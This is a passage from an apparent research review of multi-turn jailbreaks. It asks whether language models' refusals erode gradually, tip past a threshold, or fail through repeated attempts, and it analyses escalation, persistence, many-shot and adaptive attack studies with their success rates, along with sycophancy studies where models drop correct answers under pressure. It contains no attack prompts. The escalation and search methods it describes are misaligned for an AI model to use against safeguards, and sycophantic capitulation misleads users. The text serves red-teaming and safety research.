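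Scores for individual conversations would help more than the average of the three shuffles, which hides how results differ between orders. If shuffling the history leaves a model on one side of a boundary or the other, repeated sampling should give almost all refusals for some orders and almost all compliance for others. If shuffling only weakens the push toward compliance, many orders should give a mixture.

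The effect of inserted refusals fits the carry-over Simhi and colleagues found when they held the question fixed. Both studies suggest that a refusal makes later refusals more likely.

### How attention could produce a tipping point

None of the findings so far explains why a model should have a boundary. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, offer a possible mechanism. They are physicists, and they start from a single attention head, the component with which a language model combines earlier text into a basis for its next word. Their model runs as follows:

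1. Vectors stand for the prompt (A), a desirable output (B) and an undesirable output (D). The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point in similar directions.
2. The attention head forms a context vector c, which is a weighted average of everything written so far. An item's weight grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest item.
3. The next output is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with c.
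4. That output joins the text, and the process starts again.

Suppose that the prompt favours the desirable output, so A·B is larger than A·D. The first output is then B. Each further B reduces the prompt's share of the average, so c drifts away from A and towards B. One would expect this to make B ever safer, and it does if B·B is larger than B·D. But if D is a long vector that points in roughly the same direction as B, then B·D can be larger than B·B. Every desirable output then gives more support to D than to B itself. The switch comes when c·D = c·B. In the form that Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, give for a single attention head, the number of desirable outputs before the switch is

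n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] × exp(B·A − B·B)

rounded up to a whole number. The numerator is the prompt's initial bias towards B, and the denominator is the amount by which each new B favours D. The exponential is the prompt's weight relative to that of one B.

As an invented example, let A = (1, −1), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.55). The formula gives 0.45 / 0.1 × 1 = 4.5, so the model produces five desirable outputs and then an undesirable one. The table also shows the probability of choosing D when the model samples at two temperatures instead of always taking the highest-scoring output.

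| Desirable outputs so far | Lead of D over B | Chance of D at temperature 1 | Chance of D at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.450 | 38.9% | practically 0% |
| 1 | −0.175 | 45.6% | practically 0% |
| 2 | −0.083 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 3 | −0.038 | 49.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | −0.010 | 49.8% | 27% |
| 5 | +0.008 | 50.2% | 70% |

The lead in the second column never jumps, and it changes fastest at the beginning and slowest around the crossing. The switch is abrupt only because the leading option gets all the probability. At a temperature of 1, the same mechanism moves the odds slowly towards even. Longer vectors would have the same effect as a lower temperature. Up to the crossing, the model therefore describes gradual change with a sharp rule for reading it out, and it supports the gradual view as much as the threshold view.

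After the crossing, the behavior looks more like a second state. Once the text contains a D, it favors further Ds, because D·D is larger than D·B. In the example, the first undesirable output raises the lead from 0.008 to about 0.12. This feedback could hold a model in a complying state that it has only barely entered.

Johnson and Huo did not design their model for refusal, and it fits awkwardly. If refusal is the desirable output B, a delayed switch requires that accumulating refusals favour compliance. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they inserted refusals. In the model, this means that B·B is larger than B·D, so refusal is stable and only text from the user can dislodge it. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) allows for this by summing over all earlier items in the conversation. Items that point towards D bring the switch forward,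 and items that point away from it delay the switch. When refusal is the stable output, the model is left with a sum to which each piece of context contributes separately, which is close to the gradual view.

### Tests on real models

The 2025 paper tested its formula only against a numerical simulation of the same attention head, and both put the switch at step 10. The February 2026 paper on competition for attention reported the first tests on real language models. Johnson and Huo used six small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2. To obtain B and D, they averaged the activations for six desirable and six undesirable phrases, such as statements that the Earth is round or flat. They then asked each model about the shape of the Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether hurting people is fun, and predicted whether undesirable content would appear immediately or after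 a delay.

The formula's prediction was right in 16 of 18 cases. Most models went wrong immediately, so always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 cases, only three fewer.

Even the 16 are weaker evidence than they seem. The prediction is "immediate" if, after the first generated token, the model's activations have a larger dot product with D than with B. The observed switch is the first token at which this is true, so for a switch at the first token, prediction and observation are the same calculation. In a more informative check, another language model classified the generated sentences by meaning. Its labels agreed with the calculation on whether undesirable content appeared in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, since a sentence that denies that the Earth is flat has activations similar to one that asserts it. "Undesirable" also included off-topic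 or degenerate sentences, which very small models often produce.

The July 2026 paper extends the theory to many layers. In this version, additional layers preserve more of the prompt's influence and so delay the switch, up to a limit. Across the original six models and an added 12-billion-parameter model, the rule was correct in 19 of 21 cases, using the same definition of an observed switch.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, May 2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in real conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The best predictor of undesirable content in the next reply was the share of such content earlier in the conversation (an odds ratio of 4.7), followed by undesirable content in the user's latest message (2.7). Conversation length made no detectable difference (1.04).

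This matches the evidence that the content of the context matters and its length hardly does, but it does not show a threshold. Johnson and Huo used logistic regression, which assumes that each predictor shifts the log-odds of the outcome in proportion to its size. The gradual view makes the same assumption. They also analyzed labels for each message, not activations, so they did not test the crossing condition.

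None of these tests measured refusal. GPT-2 and the other models whose activations Johnson and Huo measured had no refusal training. Johnson and Huo did compare their axis, the difference D − B, with a refusal direction computed for the 12-billion-parameter model. The cosine between the two was 0.04 for a harmless factual question and 0.38 to 0.65 for the three loaded topics. The two directions overlap, but a result about one does not carry over to the other. For commercial chatbots that do refuse, Johnson and Huo offer only a qualitative comparison with published reports of harmful replies. A proper test would take a chat model with refusal training, define B by refusals and D by compliant replies, and predict the turn at which sampled replies change.

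### What "phase transition" means in physics

Li and colleagues call the changes they saw phase transitions. In ordinary speech the term means any sudden change in kind, but physicists use it more narrowly for a singularity, a point at which some property of a system jumps or changes slope instantaneously. In a system with a finite number of particles, properties change smoothly. The change gets steeper as the system grows, and becomes a true singularity only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

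Phase transitions are of two main kinds, continuous and abrupt. Iron goes through a continuous transition when heated to about 770 °C, as its magnetism fades smoothly to zero. Near that temperature its magnetic fluctuations grow, with larger and larger regions changing direction together, and it recovers more and more slowly from disturbances. Water freezing is an abrupt transition, in which the density jumps. In abrupt transitions the two phases can exist side by side, and there can be hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction of approach. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C as it cools, although ice melts at 0 °C when warmed.

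A tipping point is a different concept. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) uses the phrase as the everyday name for a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears as an outside condition slowly changes, forcing the system into another state. This can happen in a system with few parts. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes another kind, noise-induced tipping, in which the original state remains stable but a large enough random fluctuation carries the system out of it. A model that keeps the same refusal probability and eventually fails to refuse by chance would resemble noise-induced tipping more than a bifurcation.

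Neither of these fits Johnson and Huo's crossing condition well. In their deterministic model, the vectors stay fixed while the text grows, and no stable state disappears. When a delayed switch occurs, the desirable output was never stable, and D took some time to overtake it. Huo and Johnson's term from July 2026, a first passage in a system with finitely many layers, is more accurate.

To show a phase transition in refusal, a study would have to specify what grows (the model, the number of examples or the length of the conversation) and show that the transition width shrinks relative to the total context as it grows. None of these studies measured this. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but they report the large drop from 2.35 to 0.13 at only one size. For the larger model they report only a failure rate of 85.5%, which doesn't measure the width.

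Growing fluctuations can be a misleading sign of a threshold. Sampled replies vary most at the crossover point because refusal and compliance are equally likely there, and this happens even if the probability of refusal falls gradually. To support a threshold, the fluctuations would have to grow in a quantity whose variance need not peak at the crossover, such as the refusal projection across many conversations of the same length.

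Slow recovery from disturbances would be better evidence of a threshold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes how a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it nears a bifurcation, which also raises its variance. For a language model, a researcher could insert a refusal at different points in a conversation and count the turns until its effect wears off. Li and colleagues inserted refusals but scored only the final reply, so their test cannot measure recovery time. Even a test that did measure it might not be conclusive. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* shows that such signs may appear only very close to the tipping point, and some systems show them without ever tipping.

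### Hysteresis

Researchers have come closer to measuring hysteresis in language models than any of the physicist's other marks, though for a behaviour other than refusal. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Across 14 combinations of models and datasets, simulated users argued for a wrong answer before a final instruction to answer factually. The lasting effect of the pressure, which the study calls the hysteresis gap, was 0.303, compared with −0.007 after the same number of neutral turns. Insistence alone did not cause the gap, since models whose users had argued for the correct answer gave that answer a probability of 0.755 and the wrong one only 0.053.

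An instruction to start afresh therefore does not undo the effect of earlier turns. If refusal behaves the same way, that would be a problem for a safety measure that only reminds a model of its rules. But this is not strictly hysteresis. To test for hysteresis, a physicist returns the temperature or magnetic field to its old value and checks whether the material also returns to its old state. Here, the original conditions had not been restored, because the wrong arguments were still in the context when the model answered.

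A system shows hysteresis if it stays in a new state after the conditions that caused the switch are reversed. For a language model without a separate memory, fully reversing the conditions means deleting the added text, which must also remove the effect, because the model's refusal probability depends only on the text it is given. Hysteresis can therefore exist only relative to a coarser measure, such as the number of compliant examples minus the number of refusals. To test for it, one would add compliant turns until the model starts to comply, then add refusals until it refuses again, and compare this measure at the two switches. A clear gap between the two values would be strong evidence for two states, because a model that simply adds up the examples in its context would switch back at the same value.

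None of the studies above did this for refusal. Li and colleagues came closest with shuffled histories, which contained the same turns in a different order and produced less compliance. This shows that compliance depends on the path, as hysteresis requires, but the same result would follow if recent turns had more influence than older ones.

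## The case that later turns are further attempts

Someone who makes a harmful request ten times has ten chances of success, even if the model is just as likely to refuse the tenth time as the first. On the repeated-attempts view, this is the main reason attacks succeed in long conversations, and the model's tendency to refuse doesn't have to erode or flip. The attacker also learns from each refusal that one wording failed, and can adjust the next request.

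The results with shuffled and shortened histories in the previous section rule out the extreme form of this view, that earlier turns have no effect. A moderate form could still be true, in which earlier turns have some effect but most of the gap between one turn and ten comes from extra chances and from what the attacker learns.

If extra chances explain the successes, refusal should be about equally likely to fail at every turn. If feedback does, later requests should succeed more often than earlier ones, but only because their wording has improved. The last request should then work about as well in a new conversation as at the end of the old one.

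### A constant hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's relapse. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied it to conversations in which a model eventually changes a correct answer, and their definitions work equally well for refusal. If T is the turn at which refusal first fails, the hazard at turn t is

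h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance that refusal holds through turn t is the product of the chances of getting past each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is a constant 20% per turn, the model refuses for all five turns with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so the attack succeeds within five turns 67% of the time. The table compares this with an invented case of gradual erosion, in which the log-odds of compliance start at −4 and rise by 1 each turn.

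| Turn | Constant hazard | First success at this turn | Rising hazard | First success at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 10.2% | 26.9% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 8.2% | 50% | 30.1% |
| Total | | 67% | | 70% |

The two cases end with nearly the same success rate, so the rate after five turns is not enough to distinguish them, but the timing of the successes is. With a constant hazard, the first turn has the most successes, and later turns have fewer because fewer conversations are still going. With a rising hazard, most successes come late.

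### Early successes in *ADVERSA*

*ADVERSA* (March 2026) reports when attacks succeeded. It fine-tuned a model to act as the attacker and gave it five harmful goals to pursue against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation for each pairing of goal and model. Each of the 15 conversations lasted up to ten rounds and stopped at the first success. The three target models also scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a success required a median score of at least 4.

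The attacker succeeded in four conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in round 1 twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so once. GPT-5.2 refused in round 1 and complied in round 2, after the attacker gave a different purpose for the request. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10.

| Round | Rounds played | Successes | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
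| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| 3 to 10 | 88 | 0 | 0% (95% upper bound about 3%) |

A constant hazard fits these figures poorly. Of the 115 rounds, 27 were first or second rounds, so each success would have had about a 23% chance of falling among them, and all four would have fallen there about 0.3% of the time. If the hazard had stayed at its first-round value of 20%, about 13 of the 15 conversations would have ended in success.

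The hazard fell, which is also the opposite of what erosion predicts. There is no sign of a threshold either, unless it lay beyond round ten. The scores of the 11 failed conversations never climbed towards compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about whether to give a reply a 1 or a 2, so movement between those grades means little.

The fall has at least three possible causes. The easiest requests may have succeeded at once and left only the harder ones, a selection effect discussed in a later section. Refusals may have made further refusals more likely, as Simhi and colleagues found when they held the question fixed. The attacker may also have got worse.

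The last possibility is serious because the attacker had learned from single requests, not conversations. In earlier trial runs of 30 turns, it drifted off its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. For the reported experiment, the author cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on task. The paper describes no drift in these shorter conversations, but the attacker refused to write a request in three rounds, all against Gemini. A more capable attacker might have made better use of rounds 3 to 10.

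The study also had only one conversation per pairing, so we can't tell how often each would succeed if repeated. Two of the four successes involved the same goal, so they aren't fully independent. The 0.3% should be treated with caution for that reason, and because the cut-off after round 2 was chosen after looking at the results.

### What a larger budget buys

Giving an attacker more attempts raises its success rate, though the size of the increase varies widely by method. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five automated attack methods on 159 harmful requests and four models. It first allowed up to 50 exchanges per request, then at most ten, with no restarts and no more than three retries per turn.

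Three of the methods respond to failure by backtracking, restarting or changing their approach. The smaller budget lowered their success rates by 12 to 36 percentage points. The other two rely on gradual escalation, and their rates changed much less, by between a gain of 5 points and a loss of 7.5. Much of the first three methods' success therefore comes from searching, but this isn't true of every long conversation.

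Even for the methods that search, early exchanges appear to have been more likely to succeed than later ones, as in *ADVERSA*. One such method succeeded on 76.6% of requests against Llama-3-8B with a budget of 50 exchanges and 45.3% with a budget of ten. If each exchange had the same chance of succeeding after the earlier ones had failed, a method that reached 76.6% over 50 exchanges would reach only about 25% over ten. The comparison is rough, because some exchanges only prepare for a later request and few conversations would use the whole budget.

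Zhang and colleagues also repeated whole attacks and found that with more runs, more requests had at least one success. A method that kept the same general strategy and relied on random variation in its wording eventually did about as well as one that switched strategies between runs. Each run started with an empty conversation, so accumulated context can't explain why later runs added successes. This is good evidence that extra attempts matter, at least in separate conversations.

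Feedback also seems to help. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks that includes new experiments, compared an attacker that followed a fixed plan with one that chose each step after reading the conversation so far. Both had seven turns. The fixed plan succeeded on 27% to 77% of requests, depending on the target model. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 47% to 98%, and its gain on each model was between 20 and 28 points. It could also choose from a pool of plans, so feedback may account for only part of the gain.

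### Replaying the end of a conversation

If earlier turns mainly help the attacker find a good request, they should be unnecessary once the attacker has found it. In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. From conversations where the attack had succeeded, they removed the attacker's messages one at a time, starting with the first. They then sent the remaining messages word for word in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies.

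For a conversation with j messages, let v be the score that the attack originally reached and v(k) the score when only the last k messages are replayed. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, give or take a small tolerance ε:

H = the smallest k for which v(k) ≥ v − ε

Dividing H by j gives a ratio between 0 and 1. A ratio of 1 means that the attack needed every message.

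Wei and colleagues measured what share of the messages in a successful conversation was enough to get the same result again. They did this for two automated methods, one run against Llama-3.3-70B and the other against Llama-3.1-8B. For two-message conversations, the average shares were 0.73 and 0.68. The share in each of these conversations can only be 0.5 or 1, so the final message was enough by itself in about 54% and 64% of cases. The average was around 0.5 to 0.6 for longer conversations, and 0.51 for the largest group of five-message successes, which had 111 conversations.

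The finding also held for failed conversations. Wei and colleagues replayed these up to their best-scoring reply, and those that had reached a 4 out of 5 had an average ratio of 0.73 at two messages and 0.53 at five.

The average of 0.51 could mean that half of each conversation was search and the other half was context that the model needed, but it could also come from a mixture in which 61% of conversations need only the last message and 39% need all five. A more basic problem is that replaying a message gives it another chance to succeed.

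The procedure replays the last message, then the last two, and so on, and records the shortest sequence that works. If history has no effect and every replay succeeds 20% of the time, the procedure will stop at one message in 20% of cases, at two in 16%, at three in 12.8%, and so on, as with the constant hazard in the first table. We can use these percentages to calculate the average length for conversations that at least one replay reproduces.

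| Messages in the original conversation | Average ratio if history has no effect | Measured average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.73 and 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.62 | around 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.56 | around 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The agreement shows that the ratio cannot settle whether history has an effect, since a real dependence on recent messages could give the same averages. The share of conversations that no replay reproduces would be more informative. In the invented case, it is 64% for two messages and 33% for five, but it would be close to zero if the recent messages reliably caused the result. Repeating each replay many times would be better still, and Wei and colleagues suggest repeated replays as an improvement.

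They also distinguish recovering a success from discovering it, since the removed turns may have been essential for finding the later messages. This fits the feedback part of the repeated-attempts view, in which the attacker learns from early turns that don't change the model. The replays don't show whether this happened, because they start from messages the attacker had already found.

In Russinovich and colleagues' example, though, the same final request was far less likely to succeed without the first of the earlier turns, so those turns did more than give the attacker information.

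### Persistence against escalation

The simplest test of the repeated-attempts view is to keep asking. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests and four models, comparing three approaches:

- A single direct request.
- Persistence, in which the attacker responded to each refusal by rewording the request slightly, up to ten times, without adding any harmless context.
- Escalation, in which the conversation began with safe, related topics and became more sensitive before reaching the request.

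Persistence and escalation each ran for up to ten turns. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4. The last row of the table is calculated from the success rate of the direct request, and gives how often at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed.

| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
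| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
| Ten independent attempts (calculated) | 98% | over 99% | 72% | 40% |

Persistence raised the direct request's success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Ten independent attempts would have raised it by at least 35 points. Escalation was far more successful on every model.

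The results for asking ten times in one conversation (the persistence row) show that escalation is more than repeated asking, or at least that repeated requests in one conversation are nothing like independent draws. A researcher who measured only direct requests and escalating conversations could easily conclude otherwise, because on three of the four models escalation succeeded almost exactly as often as ten independent attempts would have.

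Requests may differ too much to share one hazard. If Llama-3 always grants 34 of the 100 requests and never grants the rest, asking again will achieve nothing. Larsen's repeated draws support this explanation, since most requests kept the same label in all 20 replies. Repetition can help only with the minority of requests that the model grants some of the time.

Earlier refusals may also hold the attacker back, because every failed attempt in the persistence condition stays in the conversation and makes the next refusal more likely. Sending the same rewordings in ten new conversations would remove this effect. If success then rose well above 9% to 18% on the two most resistant models, the earlier refusals would have been lowering it. If it stayed the same, the differences between requests would be the better explanation. Either result would help explain why whole new runs added successes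 for Zhang and colleagues while repeated requests in one conversation added so few here.

The escalation figures also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested the same escalation method and found that its success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% according to the method's own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. If the 71% that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues reported shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 14%, close to the 12% for the direct request. Their figures may be less inflated, though, because they used a different judge and a stricter scale.

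This does not invalidate the comparison, because the same judge graded all three approaches. Leniency would explain the gap only if the judge were more lenient towards escalation. That is possible, since a reply at the end of a conversation about a related topic may contain relevant but harmless material that a judge could mistake for compliance. Grading all three sets of replies with several judges would resolve this.

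### The same number of turns in a different order

A second experiment in the same survey kept the number of turns constant. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues asked seven open models 50 harmful questions, each after a series of preparatory questions. The preparatory questions became steadily more sensitive, stayed mild, or were ordered so that their sensitivity did not rise steadily. If only the number of turns mattered, all three versions would work equally well.

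| Model | Steadily more sensitive | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The steadily rising order was never worse than the alternatives, but it tied with one of them on three models and clearly beat both only on Llama-3. Many of the remaining gaps are too small to trust, because with 50 questions a difference of 8 points is four questions. Two very similar set-ups can also differ by more than 20 points. In another experiment in the survey, where sensitivity also rose in even steps, the success rate was 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama-3, compared with 74% and 82% here.

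The largest differences are still hard to explain by the number of attempts. Asking the questions in random order cut the success rate on the two Vicuna models by more than 70 points. One explanation is that a sensitive question near the start provokes a refusal that carries over to later turns, but the published success rates do not show whether this happened.

In that other experiment, the success rate rose each round, from 0% to 2%, 60% and 68% on Llama-3, and from 8% to 36%, 58% and 72% on Gemma-2-9B. The Llama-3 results look like a threshold and the Gemma-2-9B results like gradual erosion, but both are averages over 50 questions, and single conversations could follow a different pattern. The questions also changed from round to round, so some of the increase may come from their content rather than from anything that built up over earlier rounds.

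### What makes a model change its answer

Larger studies of the hazard exist for a different kind of failure, in which a model abandons a correct answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman analysed 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model had answered correctly. The simulated user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming to be an expert. They counted the first answer that departed from the correct one as the failure.

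The study measured how much the meaning of the user's messages changed. The drift between two consecutive messages is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent the messages' meaning. Cumulative drift is the sum of these drifts up to the current turn.

Abrupt changes between messages were associated with a much higher hazard of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in this message-to-message drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift, in contrast, was associated with later failure. In a second type of statistical model, the expected time to failure was 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the language model. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models adapt to a conversation that changes slowly.

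The risk of failure depended strongly on what the user had just written, so a constant hazard does not fit these data. The protective effect of cumulative drift is less certain. The quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while the low-drift group typically lasted nearly all eight. Both results can hold if conversations with high cumulative drift also have more abrupt changes, because the statistical models adjust for those changes and the simple comparison does not.

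The figures of 1.4 to 2.6 may also be circular, because the model behind them uses a summary of drift for each conversation. If the summary stops when the answer changes, conversations that last longer will have more drift simply because they have more messages. The apparent protection would then be an artefact. The first type of model, which compares conversations turn by turn, largely avoids this problem and also gives a lower hazard, so the effect may be real but smaller than it looks.

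Applying these results directly to refusal would be a mistake. The study measured sycophantic failures, and safety training does not reinforce a correct answer about astronomy the way it reinforces refusing a request for malware. The challenges also came from eight fixed templates, so drift partly reflects the order of the templates. The evidence on refusal even points in the other direction. An escalating conversation accumulates more drift than one that repeats the same request, because it moves further from its starting point, yet escalation was the approach that succeeded.

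## How steadily accumulating evidence can produce a sudden switch

When Li, Wulianghai and colleagues asked steadily more sensitive questions, their success rate rose round by round on Gemma-2-9B but jumped from 2% to 60% in a single round on Llama-3. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an account in which one mechanism could produce both patterns. They treat a language model as if it were estimating which behaviour its context calls for, with each example in the prompt as a piece of evidence. On this account, evidence that accumulates steadily can cause a sudden change in the probability of a given reply.

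Their account also covers activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Arditi and colleagues used steering to make a model refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. Steering is useful here because a researcher can increase it in small, equal amounts, which is hard to do with a conversation.

### From prior odds to a crossover point

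Let c be the behaviour that the examples in a prompt display, and c′ any other behaviour. The derivation has five steps.

1. Prior odds. Before it has seen any examples, the model gives c some probability p(c). The log prior odds, b = log[p(c) / p(c′)], are negative if training has made c unlikely.

2. Bayes' rule. After a context x, the log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the evidence, which is the logarithm of how much better c explains the context than c′ does:

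   log o(c|x) = b + log[p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The S-shaped logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the log-odds of the behaviour into its probability, p(c|x) = σ(log o(c|x)).

3. Evidence per shot. Each example that conflicts with a behaviour lowers that behaviour's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. If all N examples display c, only c′ loses, and it loses N times. The evidence for c is then proportional to N.

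4. A discount for later shots. Real models gain less from later examples. Following earlier work on many-shot prompts, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's surprise at the nth example exceeds its eventual floor by A/n^α. Summed over N examples, this comes to roughly A·N^(1−α) / (1−α). Writing γ for A / (1−α) gives total evidence of γN^(1−α). If α is 0.5, the total grows as the square root of N, and the hundredth example adds about a twentieth of what the first one did.

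5. Steering. Suppose that a weighted sum of the model's activations gives the log-odds of c. Adding a vector d to the activations m times then raises the log-odds by m times a constant, a, whatever the prompt. Because this shift doesn't depend on the input, Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior.

Together, these steps give the full formula:

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

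Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies only while a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the behaviour without any examples. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the behaviour rarer as examples accumulate. The final formula has the right sign.)

Nothing in the formula represents a threshold. The crossover is simply where a smooth curve passes 50%.

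### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the behaviour be compliance. Without steering, the log-odds of compliance are √N − 6. The last two columns add an intervention that raises the log-odds by 2.

| Shots | Log-odds of compliance | Chance of compliance | Log-odds with +2 | Chance with +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
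| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

The crossover from refusal to compliance comes at 36 shots without the intervention and at 16 with it. Without the intervention, the chance of compliance rises from 10% at about 14 shots to 90% at about 67. No single example raises that chance by much more than two percentage points, so anyone who adds examples one at a time will see refusal erode gradually.

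The same curve looks more sudden on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis from 0 to 128 shots, the climb from 10% to 90% starts near the left edge and takes up about two fifths of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 128, compliance stays below 10% for more than half the width, then reaches 90% within a little over two more doublings of the shot count. Bigelow and colleagues also expect learning to look sudden when plotted this way.

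The intervention always adds 2 to the log-odds of compliance, but it raises the compliance rate by less than two percentage points at 0 shots and by 38 percentage points at 16 shots.

The formula also gives a new way to look at the disagreement about training in the case for gradual erosion. Anil and colleagues found that training made the model safer at the start but did not change how quickly its resistance fell, which here corresponds to a more negative b. Ackerman and Panickssery reduced the effect of each example, which corresponds to a smaller γ. In the invented case, doubling b to −12 and halving γ to 0.5 both move the crossover from 36 shots to 144. But the transitions differ:

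| Change to the model | Crossover | 10% compliance at | 90% compliance at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 shots | 14 shots | 67 shots |
| b doubled to −12 | 144 shots | 96 shots | 202 shots |
| γ halved to 0.5 | 144 shots | 58 shots | 269 shots |

Stronger initial refusal delays the switch and makes it sharper relative to the length of the prompt. Weaker evidence also delays the switch but doesn't make it relatively sharper, and if γ falls to zero, the switch never happens. If the formula holds for refusal, a model with a lot of safety training could therefore seem to have a threshold simply because it started far from the point where it switches.

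### The size of a step

The same mechanism, with a different step size, can take a conversation through the same probabilities much faster. Suppose the conversation also starts at −6 and each turn adds 2 to the log-odds. Each turn then corresponds to moving down one row in the first three columns of the first table. The probability of compliance is 12% after the second turn and 88% after the fourth. The same rise took 48 examples in the many-shot prompt.

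Even steps of 2 are not quite abrupt under the definition used here, because the transition width is 2.2 turns. About half of the replies sampled after the third turn would comply. A turn has to add more than 4.4 to be abrupt, as the first turn in Russinovich and colleagues' example did. Pasting in 100 of the invented examples at once would also be abrupt, since it would add 10.

For the two models at the start of this section, the largest step between rounds, converted to log-odds, was about 4.3 on Llama-3 and 1.9 on Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3's jump could therefore be the same process as Gemma's gradual shift, with more of the change happening in one round. These steps come from averages, so they are only a rough guide to any one conversation.

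The accumulation account could explain any flip, and so couldn't be tested, if we inferred how much evidence a turn carries only from the jump it produced. We can test it by dividing the turn. If a long message takes a model's probability of complying from 2% to 98%, adding the message in pieces should reveal intermediate probabilities, unless one piece carries nearly all the evidence. A model with two distinct states would jump between them however finely the message was divided. Russinovich and colleagues did something similar when they restored an earlier reply sentence by sentence and saw compliance rise.

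### Tests on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, with one set for each. The examples in each prompt showed the answers a person with the trait would give. "Yes" matched the trait for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general drift towards saying yes would not look like adopting the persona.

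They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula's four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages per model and question set. To check the fit, they repeatedly withheld the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted them from the rest.

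| Model | Correlation for answer probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These results are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but the correlations may overstate how well it fits. Many of the averages lie on the flat parts of the curve, where any S-shaped function that crosses in about the right place would fit well. The correlation for crossover points also doesn't reflect consistent errors. If every prediction were double the true value, the correlation would still be 1.

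More importantly, the tests withheld steering strengths, not numbers of examples. Every number of examples appeared in the fitting data at other strengths. The tests therefore show that the formula can predict the effect of a new steering strength, but not that someone could measure a model with up to 16 examples and predict a switch at 100, which is closer to what a developer would want to know.

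The formula held up reasonably well in three further tests:

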